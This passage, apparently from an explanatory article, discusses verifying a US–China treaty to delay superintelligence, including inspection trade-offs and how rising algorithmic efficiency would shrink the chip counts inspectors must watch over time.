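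An agreement between the United States and China would need similar checks on both sides. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, has called for one with "basic inspections and safety standards". Each country would worry that the other's inspectors might steal its secrets. People who have drafted a treaty to delay superintelligence admit that verification could leak sensitive information. They also admit that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present race creates more.

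The comparison depends on how long the limit has to last. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, inspectors who start by watching sites with 10,000 chips would have to watch sites with 270 chips after two years, and single servers with seven or eight chips after four. Limiting research into better methods would slow that growth, but officials would then have to decide what scientists may study and publish. A limit of two or three years would therefore need much less surveillance than a permanent one, and would be much harder to use for repression.
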